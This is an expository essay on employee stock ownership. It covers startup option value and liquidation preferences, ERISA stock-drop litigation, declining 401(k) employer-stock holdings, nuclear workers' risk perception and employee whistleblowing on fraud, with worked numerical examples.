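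In other companies, employees exercise options surprisingly early. Most options last ten years, but the listed companies in Oyer and Schaefer's survey reported that employees exercised about 25% of them as soon as they vested, another 31% within a year, and 21% in the year after that. Exercising early sacrifices some of an option's value. For example, if a share has doubled from $10 to $20, an option to buy it at $10 with six years left is worth about $14.20 under the Black-Scholes model, assuming 50% volatility and a 5% interest rate. Exercising it yields only $10, almost 30% less.

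*Why do Employees Exercise Stock Options Early?* notes that exercising early can be reasonable for someone who dislikes risk. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that most employees value their options above the market price, since employees who do should wait. The most likely explanation is that some employees exercise early to get the cash, some wait because they expect the stock to rise, and others forget to exercise.

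### Why a startup's headline valuation overstates its common shares

Employees of a listed company can look up its share price. Private companies have no such price, and journalists usually report a valuation based on the last sale of shares to investors. If a venture capital fund pays $100 million for a tenth of a startup, the reported valuation is $1 billion.

That calculation treats every share as equally valuable, but investors and employees usually own different kinds. Investors buy preferred shares, which normally carry a liquidation preference, the right to receive a set amount from a sale of the company before other shareholders are paid. Employees get common shares, or options on them, and split what is left.

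*Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) used legal filings to value each type of share at 135 US unicorns (private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion). Headline valuations were on average 48% above fair value, and 14 companies were overvalued by more than 100%. Common shares were overvalued by 56%, so a share with a headline price of $10 was worth about $6.40. At fair value, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

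Gornall and Strebulaev found that 15% of the companies had guaranteed recent investors a certain return if the company listed on the stock market, 24% had let them veto a listing at too low a price, and 30% had put them ahead of all other investors. Each promise raises the price investors will pay for the newest preferred shares, and therefore the headline valuation, but makes common shares worth less. A startup can thus report a higher valuation after a deal that left its employees worse off. Strebulaev told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that some companies had promised so much to preferred shareholders that their common shares were nearly worthless.

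### A $250 million sale

Suppose investors own 40% of a startup and can take either the first $200 million from a sale or 40% of the total price. An employee has options on 0.1% of all the shares, and another company buys the startup for $250 million.

The employee might expect 0.1% of the $250 million price, or $250,000. But the investors would get only $100 million for their 40%, so they choose the $200 million instead. That leaves $50 million for the common shares, which make up the other 60% of the company. The employee owns one in 600 of the common shares and gets about $83,000 before paying the exercise price.

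For any sale price X between $200 million and $500 million, the employee gets

(0.1/60) × (X − $200 million)

If the company sells for more than $500 million, the investors' 40% of the price exceeds their preference, so they convert their shares to common stock and everyone gets the same amount per share.

| Sale price | Investors get | Employee gets, before the exercise price | 0.1% of the sale price |
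| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $150 million | $150 million | $0 | $150,000 |
| $250 million | $200 million | $83,000 | $250,000 |
| $350 million | $200 million | $250,000 | $350,000 |
| $500 million | $200 million | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| $1 billion | $400 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Some investors have a stronger right, called participation, which lets them take the first $200 million and then 40% of what remains. In the $250 million sale, they would take another $20 million and the employee would get $50,000.

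If exercising the options costs a total of $100,000, the employee would get back only $83,000 and should let them expire. An employee who exercised them the year before has lost $17,000. *Silicon Valley's startup gamble faces employee scrutiny* (Axios, 2019) describes an actual case in which Amazon bought the wifi company Eero for nearly $100 million, but the terms valued employees' stock at three cents a share. Exercising their options would typically have cost them about $3 a share.

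An optimistic employee might ignore all this because, as the bottom rows of the table show, investors' preferences make no difference if the company sells for $1 billion. Preferred shares also usually convert to common stock when a company lists on the stock market. Someone who is sure of a huge success therefore has little reason to read the terms. If they are too optimistic, they will overestimate the value of their options, both by exaggerating the chance of a large sale and by ignoring the effect of investors' preferences in a small one.

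Employees also have to wait longer to find out what their equity is worth. In *Unicorn Stock Options*, Alon-Beck describes how startup workers used to accept lower salaries and hope to cash in when the company listed, while today's large startups can raise enough money privately to postpone listing for many years. Employees who leave before the listing often have only a few months to exercise their options, and must pay for shares that may be impossible to sell. Many can't afford this, so letting options expire isn't good evidence that they have lost faith in the company.

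### Equity illusions

Aran and Murciano-Goroff (2025), in *Equity illusions*, surveyed employees to measure how well they understand startup equity and how much salary they would give up for it. Using both machine learning and conventional statistics, they found that employees often responded to economically unimportant details and misread important ones.

*When It Comes to Compensation, More Equity Isn't Always Better* (Harvard Business Review, 2023), the researchers' summary of their work, reports that people gave up more salary when an offer included more shares, even if the total value was the same. Suppose one startup has 10 million shares and offers 10,000 of them, while an otherwise identical startup has 100 million shares and offers 100,000. Both offers are for 0.1% of the company, so nobody should give up more salary for the second. A startup can increase the number of shares at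 no cost by splitting each share into ten.

Employees who overvalue an equity offer because it includes a large number of shares are not necessarily optimistic about their employer. Someone can have an accurate view of a startup's prospects and still think that 100,000 shares must be worth a fortune. The effect on their savings may be the same as that of optimism, since they accept less cash and end up with more of their wealth in the company. Researchers therefore shouldn't infer optimism about the company from the salary an employee gave up.

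Dollar figures can mislead people too. In *Startup Equity Is Not Cash and AI Bubble Makes It Worse*, Carta, which manages share records for private companies, warns startups not to describe options as though they were salary. In its example, a startup valued at $60 million is hiring an engineer. A bad offer letter would list equity with an "annual value of $26,000", while a good one would list 15,000 options over four years, or 0.054% of the company. At that valuation, 0.054% is worth $32,400, or $8,100 a year, before the engineer pays to exercise. The $26,000 may assume that the company will grow, but an engineer who sees it beside a salary of $153,000 has no way to know that.

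Employees can make these mistakes for years without finding out. A listed company's shares may be mispriced, but sceptics can bet against them, and employees can see each day what other people would pay for them. Startup employees mostly hear about the price that the keenest investors paid in the last funding round, for a better kind of share than their own.

### Employees who would rather have cash

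Some employees prefer cash to equity. In The Billfold's *When an Employer Offers Employees Equity Instead of Cash* (2015), Jenter, who helped develop the sentiment account, compared paying people in equity to paying them in lottery tickets and said that most people prefer cash. In a survey of technology workers by Lenny's Newsletter, salary was by far the most important part of an offer, and respondents repeatedly wrote that "cash is king". A pay adviser interviewed in Carta's *New attitudes toward equity are changing the compensation equation* also found startup employees less interested in equity than during the previous boom.

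These workers may prefer cash without undervaluing equity. Suppose an employee has a quarter of their wealth in a startup's common shares for four years, and the shares have 75% volatility, the highest that Oyer and Schaefer allowed. The firm-specific variance v is then 0.53, compared with 0.0972 for the typical stock in the first section. With g = 2, a dollar of these shares is worth about 50 cents to the employee, even if they are fairly priced. If the headline price is also 56% too high, each dollar of shares at that price is worth only 32 cents. At 50% volatility, the figure is 51 cents.

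On these assumptions, an employee who values their shares at half the headline price is either about right or still overvaluing them. To justify keeping a quarter of their wealth in the more volatile shares, they would have to expect those shares to return about 27 percentage points a year more than the market.

Some employees undervalue equity, such as those at listed companies who pass up discounted shares they could sell immediately. Startup employees who treat their options as worthless may be making a similar mistake, because even at 32 cents on the dollar, a large grant can be worth more than the extra salary at another job.

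Surveys of technology workers in general also include many people who would never join a company that pays largely in equity. Such a company can hire the few who value its shares most, so its staff may be very optimistic about the stock even if most people in the industry would prefer cash.

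## The law after Enron: rights to sell, and lawsuits over falling stock

Startup employees often can't sell their shares because there is no market for them. Before 2006, many employees of listed companies couldn't sell the stock they received as matching contributions either, but only because their employers didn't let them, which US law allowed. The law still lets employees put their entire 401(k) accounts into their employer's stock, while a traditional pension fund may put in no more than 10% of its assets.

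### Why only traditional pensions have a cap

Both rules come from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA). In a traditional pension, the employer promises a set income for life and must make up any shortfall in the fund. Purcell explains that Congress imposed the 10% cap so that a company's bankruptcy would be less likely to make its pension fund insolvent too. A fund invested heavily in the employer's shares would be worth least just when the employer could no longer cover the shortfall, and the government's pension insurer would have to pay.

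Nobody promises the employee a particular amount in a 401(k)-type plan, so there is no shortfall to fill and no insurer to protect. Congress also wanted to encourage ESOPs, which could hardly exist under a 10% cap. It therefore exempted both kinds of plan from the cap, with a narrow exception for some plans that make employees put more than 1% of their pay into the stock.

The exemption mattered much less in 1974 than later. Congress didn't create the 401(k) until 1978, and employers had supplied all the money in earlier plans of this type. In 1979, traditional pensions had 29.4 million participants and plans with individual accounts had 17.5 million. By 1998, the figures were 23.0 million and 50.3 million, and the exemption covered a large part of what Americans were saving for retirement, much of it from their own pay.

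### What Congress changed after Enron

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 set rules for trading suspensions like Enron's. Plans must now give employees 30 days' notice of any suspension longer than three business days. During a suspension that affects at least half of the members, directors and executives can't trade company shares they received through their jobs. These rules are fairer, but they would have saved Enron's employees little, because most of the fall in the share price came before the suspension.

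The Pension Protection Act of 2006 gave employees of listed companies a right to sell their company stock. According to Munnell (2023), in *The Saga of Company Stock in 401(k) Plans*, they may sell stock bought with their own contributions at any time, and stock from the employer after three years. The right doesn't cover ESOPs that hold neither employees' own contributions nor matching ones.

Congress considered stronger measures. Senators Barbara Boxer and Jon Corzine proposed capping employer stock at 20% of an employee's account, but their bill made no progress. In March 2002, a Senate committee approved a bill with a milder limit that would have let a company offer its stock as an investment or use it for matching contributions, but not both. The same bill would have given employees half the seats on the board that held a large plan's assets and ordered a study of insurance for 401(k)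 accounts. Purcell reports that it never reached the Senate floor.

The either/or limit addressed a real problem, because employees buy more of their employer's stock themselves when the match also comes in stock. In Purcell's sample of 278 mostly large companies, the share of plan assets held in company stock was 17.7 percentage points higher at companies that matched in stock, after adjusting for other differences, though part of that gap is the match itself. The bill would have forced companies like Enron to choose between matching in stock and offering it as an investment option. It exempted employers that also provided a good traditional pension, whose employees could better bear the risk.

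### Who is responsible for the stock

Employees who lose money on their employer's stock in a retirement plan can sue the plan's fiduciaries, the people legally bound to manage the plan prudently and in its members' interest. Under ERISA, anyone with discretion over the plan's management or assets is a fiduciary to that extent, whatever their job title. So is anyone paid to give the plan investment advice.

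Fiduciaries aren't usually liable for losses from employees' investment choices if the plan gives employees real control and at least three diversified options. The Labor Department's regulations even include an example of someone who puts 100% of an account into a single stock. However, fiduciaries remain responsible for the menu of options and must keep checking that each one is suitable.

This puts company executives who are also fiduciaries in an awkward position. Suppose a finance director who sits on the benefits committee learns that an important product is dangerous. Selling the plan's shares before the public finds out would be illegal insider trading. Stopping new purchases would alarm the market, and announcing the problem would bring the price down at once. If the director does nothing, employees will keep buying shares at a price the director knows is too high. Mitchell and Utkus,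 whom Purcell quotes, pointed out that such executives might have to remove the stock from the plan while trying to inspire investors' confidence in the company.

Some executives won't feel this conflict, because they are as optimistic as everyone else. A lawsuit based on inside information doesn't help employees whose fiduciaries sincerely misjudged the company.

### The presumption of prudence

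For almost twenty years, courts gave these fiduciaries special protection. In *Moench v. Robertson* (1995), a federal appeals court reasoned that because Congress had encouraged ESOPs and excused them from diversifying, judges should presume that a fiduciary who kept the employer's stock had acted prudently. Other appeals courts adopted similar rules. In practice, employees could overcome the presumption only if their company was in terrible financial condition.

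The Supreme Court rejected the presumption in June 2014, in *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer*, a case brought by employees of an Ohio bank. According to SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis*, the bank argued that an ESOP exists partly to make employees owners, so its fiduciaries should face a different standard. The Court replied that the "benefits" a fiduciary must pursue under ERISA are financial ones. An ESOP's fiduciaries don't have to diversify, but otherwise they owe the same duty of prudence as other retirement plan fiduciaries.

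The bank's practical arguments troubled the justices more. A fiduciary could be sued for continuing to buy the stock if it fell, or for disobeying the plan's instructions to buy if it rose. Companies might then stop offering ESOPs. The Court therefore told judges to examine employees' complaints closely when the company asks for dismissal, an early stage at which the judge provisionally treats the employees' factual claims as true.

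The Court considered it generally implausible that a fiduciary should have recognized from public information alone that the market had mispriced the stock. Employees would need to point to special circumstances that made the market price unreliable. An employee who expects a listed employer's stock to beat the market because of public news is making the kind of judgment that the Court declined to require of fiduciaries.

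Employees who base a claim on inside information must describe something else the fiduciary could have done. That alternative must be legal under the securities laws, and it must be one that a prudent fiduciary would not have thought more likely to harm the fund than to help it.

### Why the new test is so hard to pass

The second requirement is hard to meet because a plan owns far more shares than it buys in a year. Suppose a plan holds a million shares priced at $100 and buys another 10,000 each month, and its fiduciary knows of a hidden problem that makes each share worth only $80. If the problem is certain to become public in a year, the million shares will lose $20 million whatever the fiduciary does. Announcing it now saves only the $20 overpayment on each new share, or $2.4 million over the year.

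Now suppose the truth might never come out. Then an announcement could cost the plan $20 million that it would otherwise have kept. If p is the chance that the truth emerges after a year, and otherwise it stays hidden, disclosure is better for the fund only if

p × $2.4 million > (1 − p) × $20 million

which requires p to be above about 89%. Even at 100%, disclosure would do more harm than good if a sudden confession frightened investors enough to take an extra $2.40 off each share. And if other members were selling 10,000 shares a month, the fund as a whole would save nothing, because members who sold would gain as much as members who bought would lose.

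This arithmetic is odd because it counts the inflated price of the plan's shares as a benefit worth preserving, though the price is inflated only because other investors don't know the truth. It also adds up gains and losses across the plan, which doesn't help a new employee who has just bought at $100.

Employees also have to explain in detail what disclosure would have done before they can demand the company's internal documents and see what the fiduciaries knew.

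### Amgen and IBM

The Supreme Court applied the test strictly in *Amgen Inc. v. Harris* (2016). Former employees of Amgen, a biotechnology company, had sued in 2007 after its stock fell. An appeals court twice let the case continue, the second time reasoning that the fiduciaries could plausibly have removed the stock from the menu without causing undue harm. The justices accepted that this might be true but found too few facts in the complaint to support it. They reversed the appeals court and left a lower court to decide whether the employees could amend the complaint.

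IBM's employees did better. The company had been trying to sell its loss-making microelectronics business, whose problems it hadn't disclosed. According to PLANSPONSOR, when IBM found a buyer, it announced that it would pay the buyer $1.5 billion to take the business and would record a pre-tax charge of $4.7 billion. The stock dropped sharply. The employees argued that the news was bound to come out and that hiding it did more harm the longer it went on. In the example above, this means that p was close to 100%. In December 2018 the appeals court in New York allowed their case, *Jander*, to go ahead. This was the first such decision by an appeals court since *Dudenhoeffer*, according to Proskauer's *Second Circuit Revives Dismissed ERISA Stock-Drop Suit* (2018).

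The Supreme Court agreed to consider whether a general argument about growing harm was enough, but never decided. IBM's fiduciaries and the government spent most of their briefs on other arguments, which the appeals court hadn't considered, so in January 2020 the justices sent the case back to that court. Two justices disagreed about one of these arguments in separate opinions, which FindLaw reproduces. Neil Gorsuch suggested that an executive who orders a public announcement is acting as a company officer, not as a plan fiduciary, and so can't be liable under ERISA for failing to make one. Elena Kagan thought this conflicted with *Dudenhoeffer*, in which the Court had ruled out a duty to disclose only where it would clash with the securities laws.

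The appeals court reinstated its decision later that year. Faegre Drinker's *Federal Courts Continue to Dismiss ERISA Stock-Drop Claims Post-Jander* (2020) calls the case a notable exception in a series of mostly unsuccessful lawsuits.

### Johnson & Johnson, Boeing and the years since

Johnson & Johnson employees sued after Reuters reported in December 2018 that the company had known for decades about asbestos in its baby powder. The company denied it, but its shares fell by more than 10%. The employees said the fiduciaries, who were senior officers, should have disclosed the problem earlier or held new contributions in cash. In *Perrone v. Johnson & Johnson* (Jordan, 2022), a federal appeals court rejected both ideas because the company's future liabilities and share price were so uncertain that a reasonable fiduciary could have expected either step to do more harm than good.

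Jordan also cited appeals courts elsewhere that had rejected the general argument about delay. One said in a 2021 case that if generic economic principles were enough, every claim would go forward, whatever its merits. Employees need facts about their own company that make early disclosure clearly better. IBM's pending sale was such a fact, but most hidden problems don't involve anything similar.

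Ordinary shareholders have had more success with the same events. Investors who accused Johnson & Johnson of securities fraud got part of their case past the dismissal stage in 2019, and the case was still pending in February 2026, when Johnson & Johnson (2026) asked the Supreme Court to intervene. Jordan saw no contradiction, since the two kinds of lawsuit have different requirements. Employees who bought the stock may also be able to benefit from an investors' lawsuit, but as deceived shareholders rather than as people whose retirement savings someone had a duty to protect.

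Companies can also hand the stock fund to an outside firm, as Boeing did. Its shares fell after two 737 MAX airliners crashed, and employees accused it of hiding safety problems. Justia's *Burke v. Boeing Co* (2022) summarises the appeals court's ruling that Boeing wasn't acting as a fiduciary when the plan kept investing in its stock, because an independent firm made those decisions. This arrangement removes the insider's conflict of interest, but it also means that executives who might know bad news have no duty to act on it for the plan. That duty falls to the outside firm, which doesn't have the inside information and can normally rely on the market price.

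Most of these lawsuits since 2014 have failed at the first stage, according to a paper by company-side lawyers for the Washington Legal Foundation (2022). The law firm Hodgson Russ describes defeats for employees of BP, Whole Foods and RadioShack. No decision since 2022 seems to have made the test easier to meet, and lawyers who sue retirement plans have turned to other claims. Gibson Dunn's *Second Quarter 2026 ERISA Litigation Update* (2026) discusses a wave of appeals about forfeitures, the employer contributions that workers lose if they leave too soon.

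Even a much easier test for these lawsuits would do little about overinvestment. The lawsuits are about stock that was overpriced because someone hid bad news, and an employee who holds too much of a fairly priced stock has no claim under ERISA.

### How far holdings have fallen

Employees nevertheless hold much less employer stock than they used to. Munnell, an economist who once wanted Congress to extend the 10% cap to 401(k) plans, reports this decline in the plans that Vanguard manages.

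| Vanguard's plans | 2005 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employers actively offering their stock | 12% | 8% |
| Participants offered employer stock | 43% | 22% |
| Participants holding any | 29% | 8% |
| Participants with more than 20% of their account in it | 18% | 3% |

The figures above count employers and participants, not dollars. In 2000, employer stock made up 18.6% of all 401(k) assets in the large database that Purcell cites. Vanguard's figures allow a rough guess at the later decline. If participants with more than 20% of their account in the stock averaged 45%, other holders averaged 8%, and everyone had the same balance, the stock's share of assets would have fallen from about 9% in 2005 to under 2% in 2022. The true figures are likely somewhat higher, because long-serving employees have bigger balances and probably hold more of the stock.

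The table also shows that the decline came from two changes of similar size. Between 2005 and 2022, the proportion of participants who were offered employer stock fell by about half, and the proportion of those offered it who held any fell from about 67% to 36%. Together, these changes cut the number of holders by almost three quarters.

Target-date funds probably explain much of the drop among participants who could still choose the stock. These funds shift from stocks toward bonds as retirement approaches, and many plans now put new members into one automatically. Together with stock index funds, they hold almost 80% of the money in 401(k)-type plans. Employees now stay in these default funds through the same inertia that once kept them in their employer's stock, so holdings of the stock could have fallen without any change in employees' opinion of the company.

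Munnell thinks employers came to see their own stock as risky for themselves as well as for staff, and cites a 2020 Vanguard study in which more than half of the companies that had once offered it no longer did. Target-date funds can't explain why so many stopped. Fear of lawsuits is a plausible motive even though employees usually lose. A company still has to pay its lawyers, and the settlements at Enron, WorldCom and Lucent came before the courts adopted the present test. But employers may also have worried about their staff's savings, or about the publicity if those savings disappeared, and we can't tell from the Vanguard figures which of these motives mattered.

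Munnell considers the right to sell the least important cause, because so few employees use it. Purcell's data support this. Of the 278 companies, 66 made employees keep the stock for a set period, and those companies' plans didn't hold significantly more of it after accounting for other differences. Many employers had also begun to relax their rules before Congress required it. In Hewitt's 2002 survey of large companies, 62% had eased their restrictions on selling matched stock or expected to that year.

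The 2006 Act may have reduced overinvestment mainly by changing what happens to employees who do nothing. It encouraged companies to enrol employees automatically, and the Labor Department then approved target-date funds as a default investment.

Falling share prices may also have contributed to the decline in employees' holdings of their employer's stock. Employees tend to buy this stock after it has done well, and the market crashed twice between 2000 and 2009. However, the holdings did not recover when stocks rose strongly for most of the following decade.

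### Selling a little at a time

Shlomo Benartzi, Richard Thaler, Stephen Utkus and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2007 using inertia to reduce the company stock employees already held. Under their "Sell More Tomorrow" plan, an employee agrees in advance to let the plan sell the stock in small instalments and invest the money elsewhere, and can drop out at any time. Employees don't have to pick the right day to sell, or regret having sold everything just before the price jumped.

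Employees would probably stick with such a plan. When the retailer described earlier redirected new match money out of its own stock in 2005, almost nobody reversed the change. Sales on a fixed schedule also avoid the insider's problem in *Dudenhoeffer*. Investors can infer nothing from a sale that the plan arranged years before, and an executive who knows bad news doesn't have to decide whether to sell.

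But gradual selling is slow. An Enron employee who agreed at the start of 2001 to sell a twelfth of their shares at the end of each quarter would still have had 75% of them when the company announced its huge loss in October. The plan works well only for people who begin long before any sign of trouble, and those people see the least need for it, which is an argument for making it automatic unless employees object.

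A cap would act faster, but it would also stop well-informed employees from acting on what they know. The formula from the first section gives an estimate of the effect on an employee who expects the stock to beat the market by 4.9 points a year and would therefore put 25% of their wealth into it. If the forecast is right, the employee loses the equivalent of 0.22 points a year under a 10% cap. If the stock turns out to have no advantage, the employee gains 0.51 points from the cap. On these assumptions, the cap is worthwhile if the forecast has less than about a 70% chance of being right.

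Supporters of employee ownership object to treating the stock as just another retirement investment. The ESOP Association took the bank's side in *Dudenhoeffer*, and Kruse and colleagues would exempt shares that employees receive on top of normal pay. A cap that reduced these grants without replacing them would leave employees poorer and weaken employee ownership.

This objection is much weaker when employees buy the stock with their own savings, because limiting those purchases takes nothing away from them. It is also weaker against automatic selling, which lets employees keep the full value of the shares they receive. But if employees steadily sold their shares, the company would eventually have few employee owners left, so people who value employee ownership for its own sake would still have reason to oppose automatic selling.

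## Nuclear plant staff and employees of misreporting firms: seeing an employer's dangers and misconduct

Employees of Johnson & Johnson and Boeing claimed in their lawsuits that their companies had kept dangers secret. Ordinary staff often work close to such dangers, or to false accounts, and may notice them before outsiders do. But they have less to check these judgments against than their judgments of the stock, because the market prices shares daily but not the chance of a reactor accident. Employees who are wrong about the stock also lose their own money, whereas the harm from an accident or a fraud may fall mostly on strangers.

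### What it means to identify with an employer

Organizational identification is how much people define themselves by their membership of an organization. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire that Fred Mael and Blake Ashforth published in 1992. Respondents rate how strongly they agree with six statements, including that they say "we" rather than "they" when they talk about the organization, that its successes are their successes, and that criticism of it feels like a personal insult.

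Identification with an employer differs from job satisfaction. Someone may like the hours and the pay but still call the company "they" rather than "we", and an exhausted nurse may hate the job but be proud of the hospital. Identification also differs from financial interest, since an employee can own valuable stock options without caring about the company. It is closer to the loyalty that Cohen used to explain employees' portfolios, although the questionnaire doesn't ask about money.

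People who feel insulted when others criticise their employer have a motive to dismiss the criticism, which could make them too optimistic about how safe or honest the employer is. But they might also see a problem clearly and either help to hide it or insist that the company fix it. A high score on the questionnaire is consistent with all three responses.

### How nuclear staff rate nuclear risks

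Kivimäki and Kalimo (1993, *Risk perception among nuclear power plant personnel*) asked 428 employees of a nuclear plant the same questions used in earlier surveys of the public and of industrial workers. The plant's employees rated nuclear power as safer than the public did and thought a serious accident less likely. They also saw no more danger in their own work than employees of other industrial companies saw in theirs.

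Nuclear staff see more risk than the public does in some kinds of radiation, though. *Radiation risk perception* (Perko, 2014) compared 332 experts who regularly worked around radiation with 1,020 members of the public. The experts saw less risk in nuclear waste and nuclear accidents, but more in medical X-rays and natural radiation.

These differences don't show that nuclear staff are too optimistic, because the public might be too pessimistic. Either group's beliefs are harder to check against outcomes than those of Google's traders, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a plant has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year. Someone who works there for 40 years has a 99.6% chance of never seeing one. If the annual chance were one in 100,000, that figure would be 99.96%, so an employee could learn almost nothing from a whole career at the plant about which estimate is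 right.

### Knowledge, self-selection or motivated belief

The simplest explanation is that nuclear staff know more. In a survey of 236 people in ten occupations at two Swedish plants, those who knew less about radiation felt more at risk from it. The experts' concern about X-rays also makes sense to anyone who knows the doses, since medical imaging supplies about half of the average American's radiation and nuclear plants supply almost none. (A normal year's dose reveals little about the danger of an accident, however.)

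In *Risk Perception and Credibility of Risk Communication*, Sjöberg (1992) reports that members of the public who know more about a risk tend to think it smaller. The correlation is only about 0.2, so knowledge accounts for about 4% of the variation in perceived risk. The effect could be larger among nuclear staff, because they know far more than almost anyone in a sample of the public.

Sjöberg suggests that experts may have formed their view of the risk first and chosen their career partly because of it. He and Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg had found that, among Swedish students aged 18 and 19, those in science and technology programmes worried much less about nuclear technology than the others did. This gap was larger than the gap between the sexes. Some of the science and technology students would later become experts, but they had no nuclear employer to defend yet.

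Perko, Adam and Stassen (2015), in *The differences in perception of radiological risks*, found a similar pattern among people who had just joined the nuclear sector. Like experienced staff, new employees rated X-rays as riskier than a nuclear accident, while members of the public with no experience of radiation rated the accident as riskier. Some of the recruits may already have had safety training, and accepting the job may have changed what they wanted to believe, so the students are better evidence for self-selection.

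If only the least worried people apply to work at nuclear plants, the staff may underestimate the danger even though none of them reasons badly. Similarly, a company that offers generous stock options can end up with employees who are optimistic about its stock.

In 1982, George Akerlof and William Dickens proposed a third explanation, that workers accept a dangerous job for its higher pay and later convince themselves it is safe. According to FEE, an economics education group, Akerlof and Dickens expected such workers not to buy safety equipment even when it was available.

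In a simplified version of their argument, a belief has benefits and drawbacks. Suppose a job carries a 1% chance of an injury that would cost the worker $100,000, and a $600 device that prevents the injury will go on sale next year. A worker who admits the danger will buy the device and gain $400 on average, but must first spend a year afraid. If avoiding that fear is worth more than $400 to the worker, the worker is better off believing the job is safe. If the injury would instead happen to a stranger, a selfish worker loses nothing by being wrong, so even slight discomfort is reason enough to deny the danger.

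If people form such beliefs this way, they should play down the hazards of their own industry in particular, and there is some evidence that they do. Stiévenart and Turcanu (2013), in *Risk perception of ionising radiation among hospital personnel*, surveyed 81 staff who worked with radiation at five Belgian hospitals. The staff thought X-rays were less risky for ordinary citizens than the public did, whereas Perko's experts thought they were riskier. General knowledge of radiation should move both groups in the same direction, so it can't easily explain why each group sees less danger than the public does in the radiation from its own workplace.

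Hospital staff also see X-rays help patients every day, which could make the risk seem smaller to them even if they have no wish to defend the hospital. The staff who used protective equipment most perceived the least risk. Akerlof and Dickens would expect the opposite, because people who think their job is safe would skip the equipment. These staff may just have been right that the equipment protected them.

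Some people who work with radiation are quite worried about it. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Exploratory study of the radiation-protection training programs in nuclear power plants* describes workers with "unfounded but very real fears" that their training didn't always address. 3CSEP's *Publications of L. Sjoberg* summarises a comparison of 45 industrial radiographers in Hungary and 29 in Britain, who use radiation to inspect things like welds. They saw little risk from radiation except from East European nuclear plants. That exception was reasonable after Chernobyl, but it was also easy to make for people who didn't work at those plants.

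### Managers, workers and contractors

Comparing people with different jobs at the same employer helps separate these explanations. Lee and Park (2017), in *A Survey on the Risk Perceptions of Employees in Nuclear Power Plants*, asked 473 employees of South Korea's nuclear operator to rate how dangerous five hazards would be to someone exposed to them, from 1 (very dangerous) to 7 (very safe).

| Hazard | Managers | Other staff | Statistically significant difference |
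| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiation exposure | 4.13 | 3.63 | Yes |
| Radioactive release | 4.18 | 3.75 | No |
| Explosion (core melt) | 4.11 | 3.85 | No |
| Fire | 3.91 | 3.93 | No |
| Solid radioactive waste | 4.80 | 4.06 | Yes |

Managers saw less danger than other staff in radiation exposure and waste. The paper's English abstract suggests the opposite, apparently because a high score was taken to mean high perceived risk. Managers also felt more able to control most of the radiation hazards and less afraid of them.

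Managers did not rate fire as safer too, so their confidence seems to be specific to radiation rather than a tendency to give more cheerful answers to everything. It could reflect better training, a stronger wish to defend nuclear power, or a job that keeps them further from the reactor. The differences are fairly small, at about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation for exposure and waste. Because the question was about harm to someone already exposed, the answers don't show that managers thought an accident less likely.

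At the two Swedish plants, most staff were satisfied with the safety measures, but temporary workers hired through outside contractors were more often dissatisfied. These workers probably identify less with the plant and have less reason to defend it. But they may also get less training or do dirtier work, in which case they could be right to feel less safe.

Attachment to a particular plant doesn't seem to be the main influence on how staff think about safety. Rollenhagen, Westerlund and Näswall (2013), in *Professional subcultures in nuclear power plants*, compared safety cultures (shared attitudes and habits) at three plants and found larger differences between departments than between plants. Maintenance workers may therefore have attitudes to safety more like those of maintenance workers elsewhere than those of engineers at their own plant. But the study covered only three plants, and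 they may have been run similarly.

Kivimäki and Kalimo come closest to testing attachment directly. They found that employees who thought a serious accident more likely were less committed to the organization. Commitment overlaps with identification, but people can want to stay at a company without defining themselves by it. The correlation could mean that committed employees dismiss signs of danger, that frightened employees lose their commitment, or that bad management both frightens employees and makes them less committed. Researchers would need to follow the same employees for years to see whether their fear or their commitment changed first.

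Self-selection has the best evidence of the three explanations, because the Swedish students differed before any employer could have influenced them. Knowledge probably contributes as well. Motivated belief fits the contrast between hospital and nuclear staff, but none of these studies isolates it, so they don't show how much of the staff's confidence is unwarranted optimism about their employer.

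### Employees who see the problem and stay quiet

Staff can also see a danger and not report it. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), an advocacy group that has long criticised nuclear safety in the United States, considers plant workers the most likely to detect safety problems. It attributes severe problems at the Millstone plant in Connecticut and Davis-Besse in Ohio to a working environment in which managers ignored workers or retaliated against them. Lee and Park's study came after a series of scandals in South Korea, including the concealment of a power failure at the Kori 1 reactor. People who conceal a power failure know it happened, so their silence is not evidence that they thought the plant was running well.

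Fraud cases provide better data on employees' silence. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the 216 cases, more than any other group, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010). Short sellers (investors who profit when a share falls) exposed 14.5%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (the stock market regulator) exposed 6.6%. In a 2007 draft, Dyck and colleagues had put employees' share at 19%.

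Hardly any individual employee speaks up, even though that record makes employees look vigilant as a group. Suppose 50 people at each company knew about the fraud and each decided independently whether to expose it. For 17% of companies to have at least one whistleblower, each person would need only a 0.4% chance of speaking up. The sample also leaves out frauds that nobody exposed, including any that employees kept quiet.

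Employees have good reasons not to report fraud. Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010) quotes the conclusion of Dyck and colleagues' study that employees "seem to lose from whistle blowing". The exception is fraud against the government, where US law lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that this reward increased detection without increasing frivolous lawsuits. Since a reward doesn't itself give employees information about fraud, at least some who stay silent without one must already know enough to report, or be able to find out.

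### How stock options can buy silence

Companies can also make silence more rewarding by granting stock options. Suppose an employee has options to buy 5,000 shares at $20, and the stock trades at $30 only because the accounts are false. With honest accounts it would trade at $18. If the employee cashes in before anyone finds out, the options pay $50,000. If the truth comes out first, they pay nothing. An employee who is certain that the accounts are false may still keep quiet, and the more certain they are, the more clearly they can see that the $50,000 depends on their silence.

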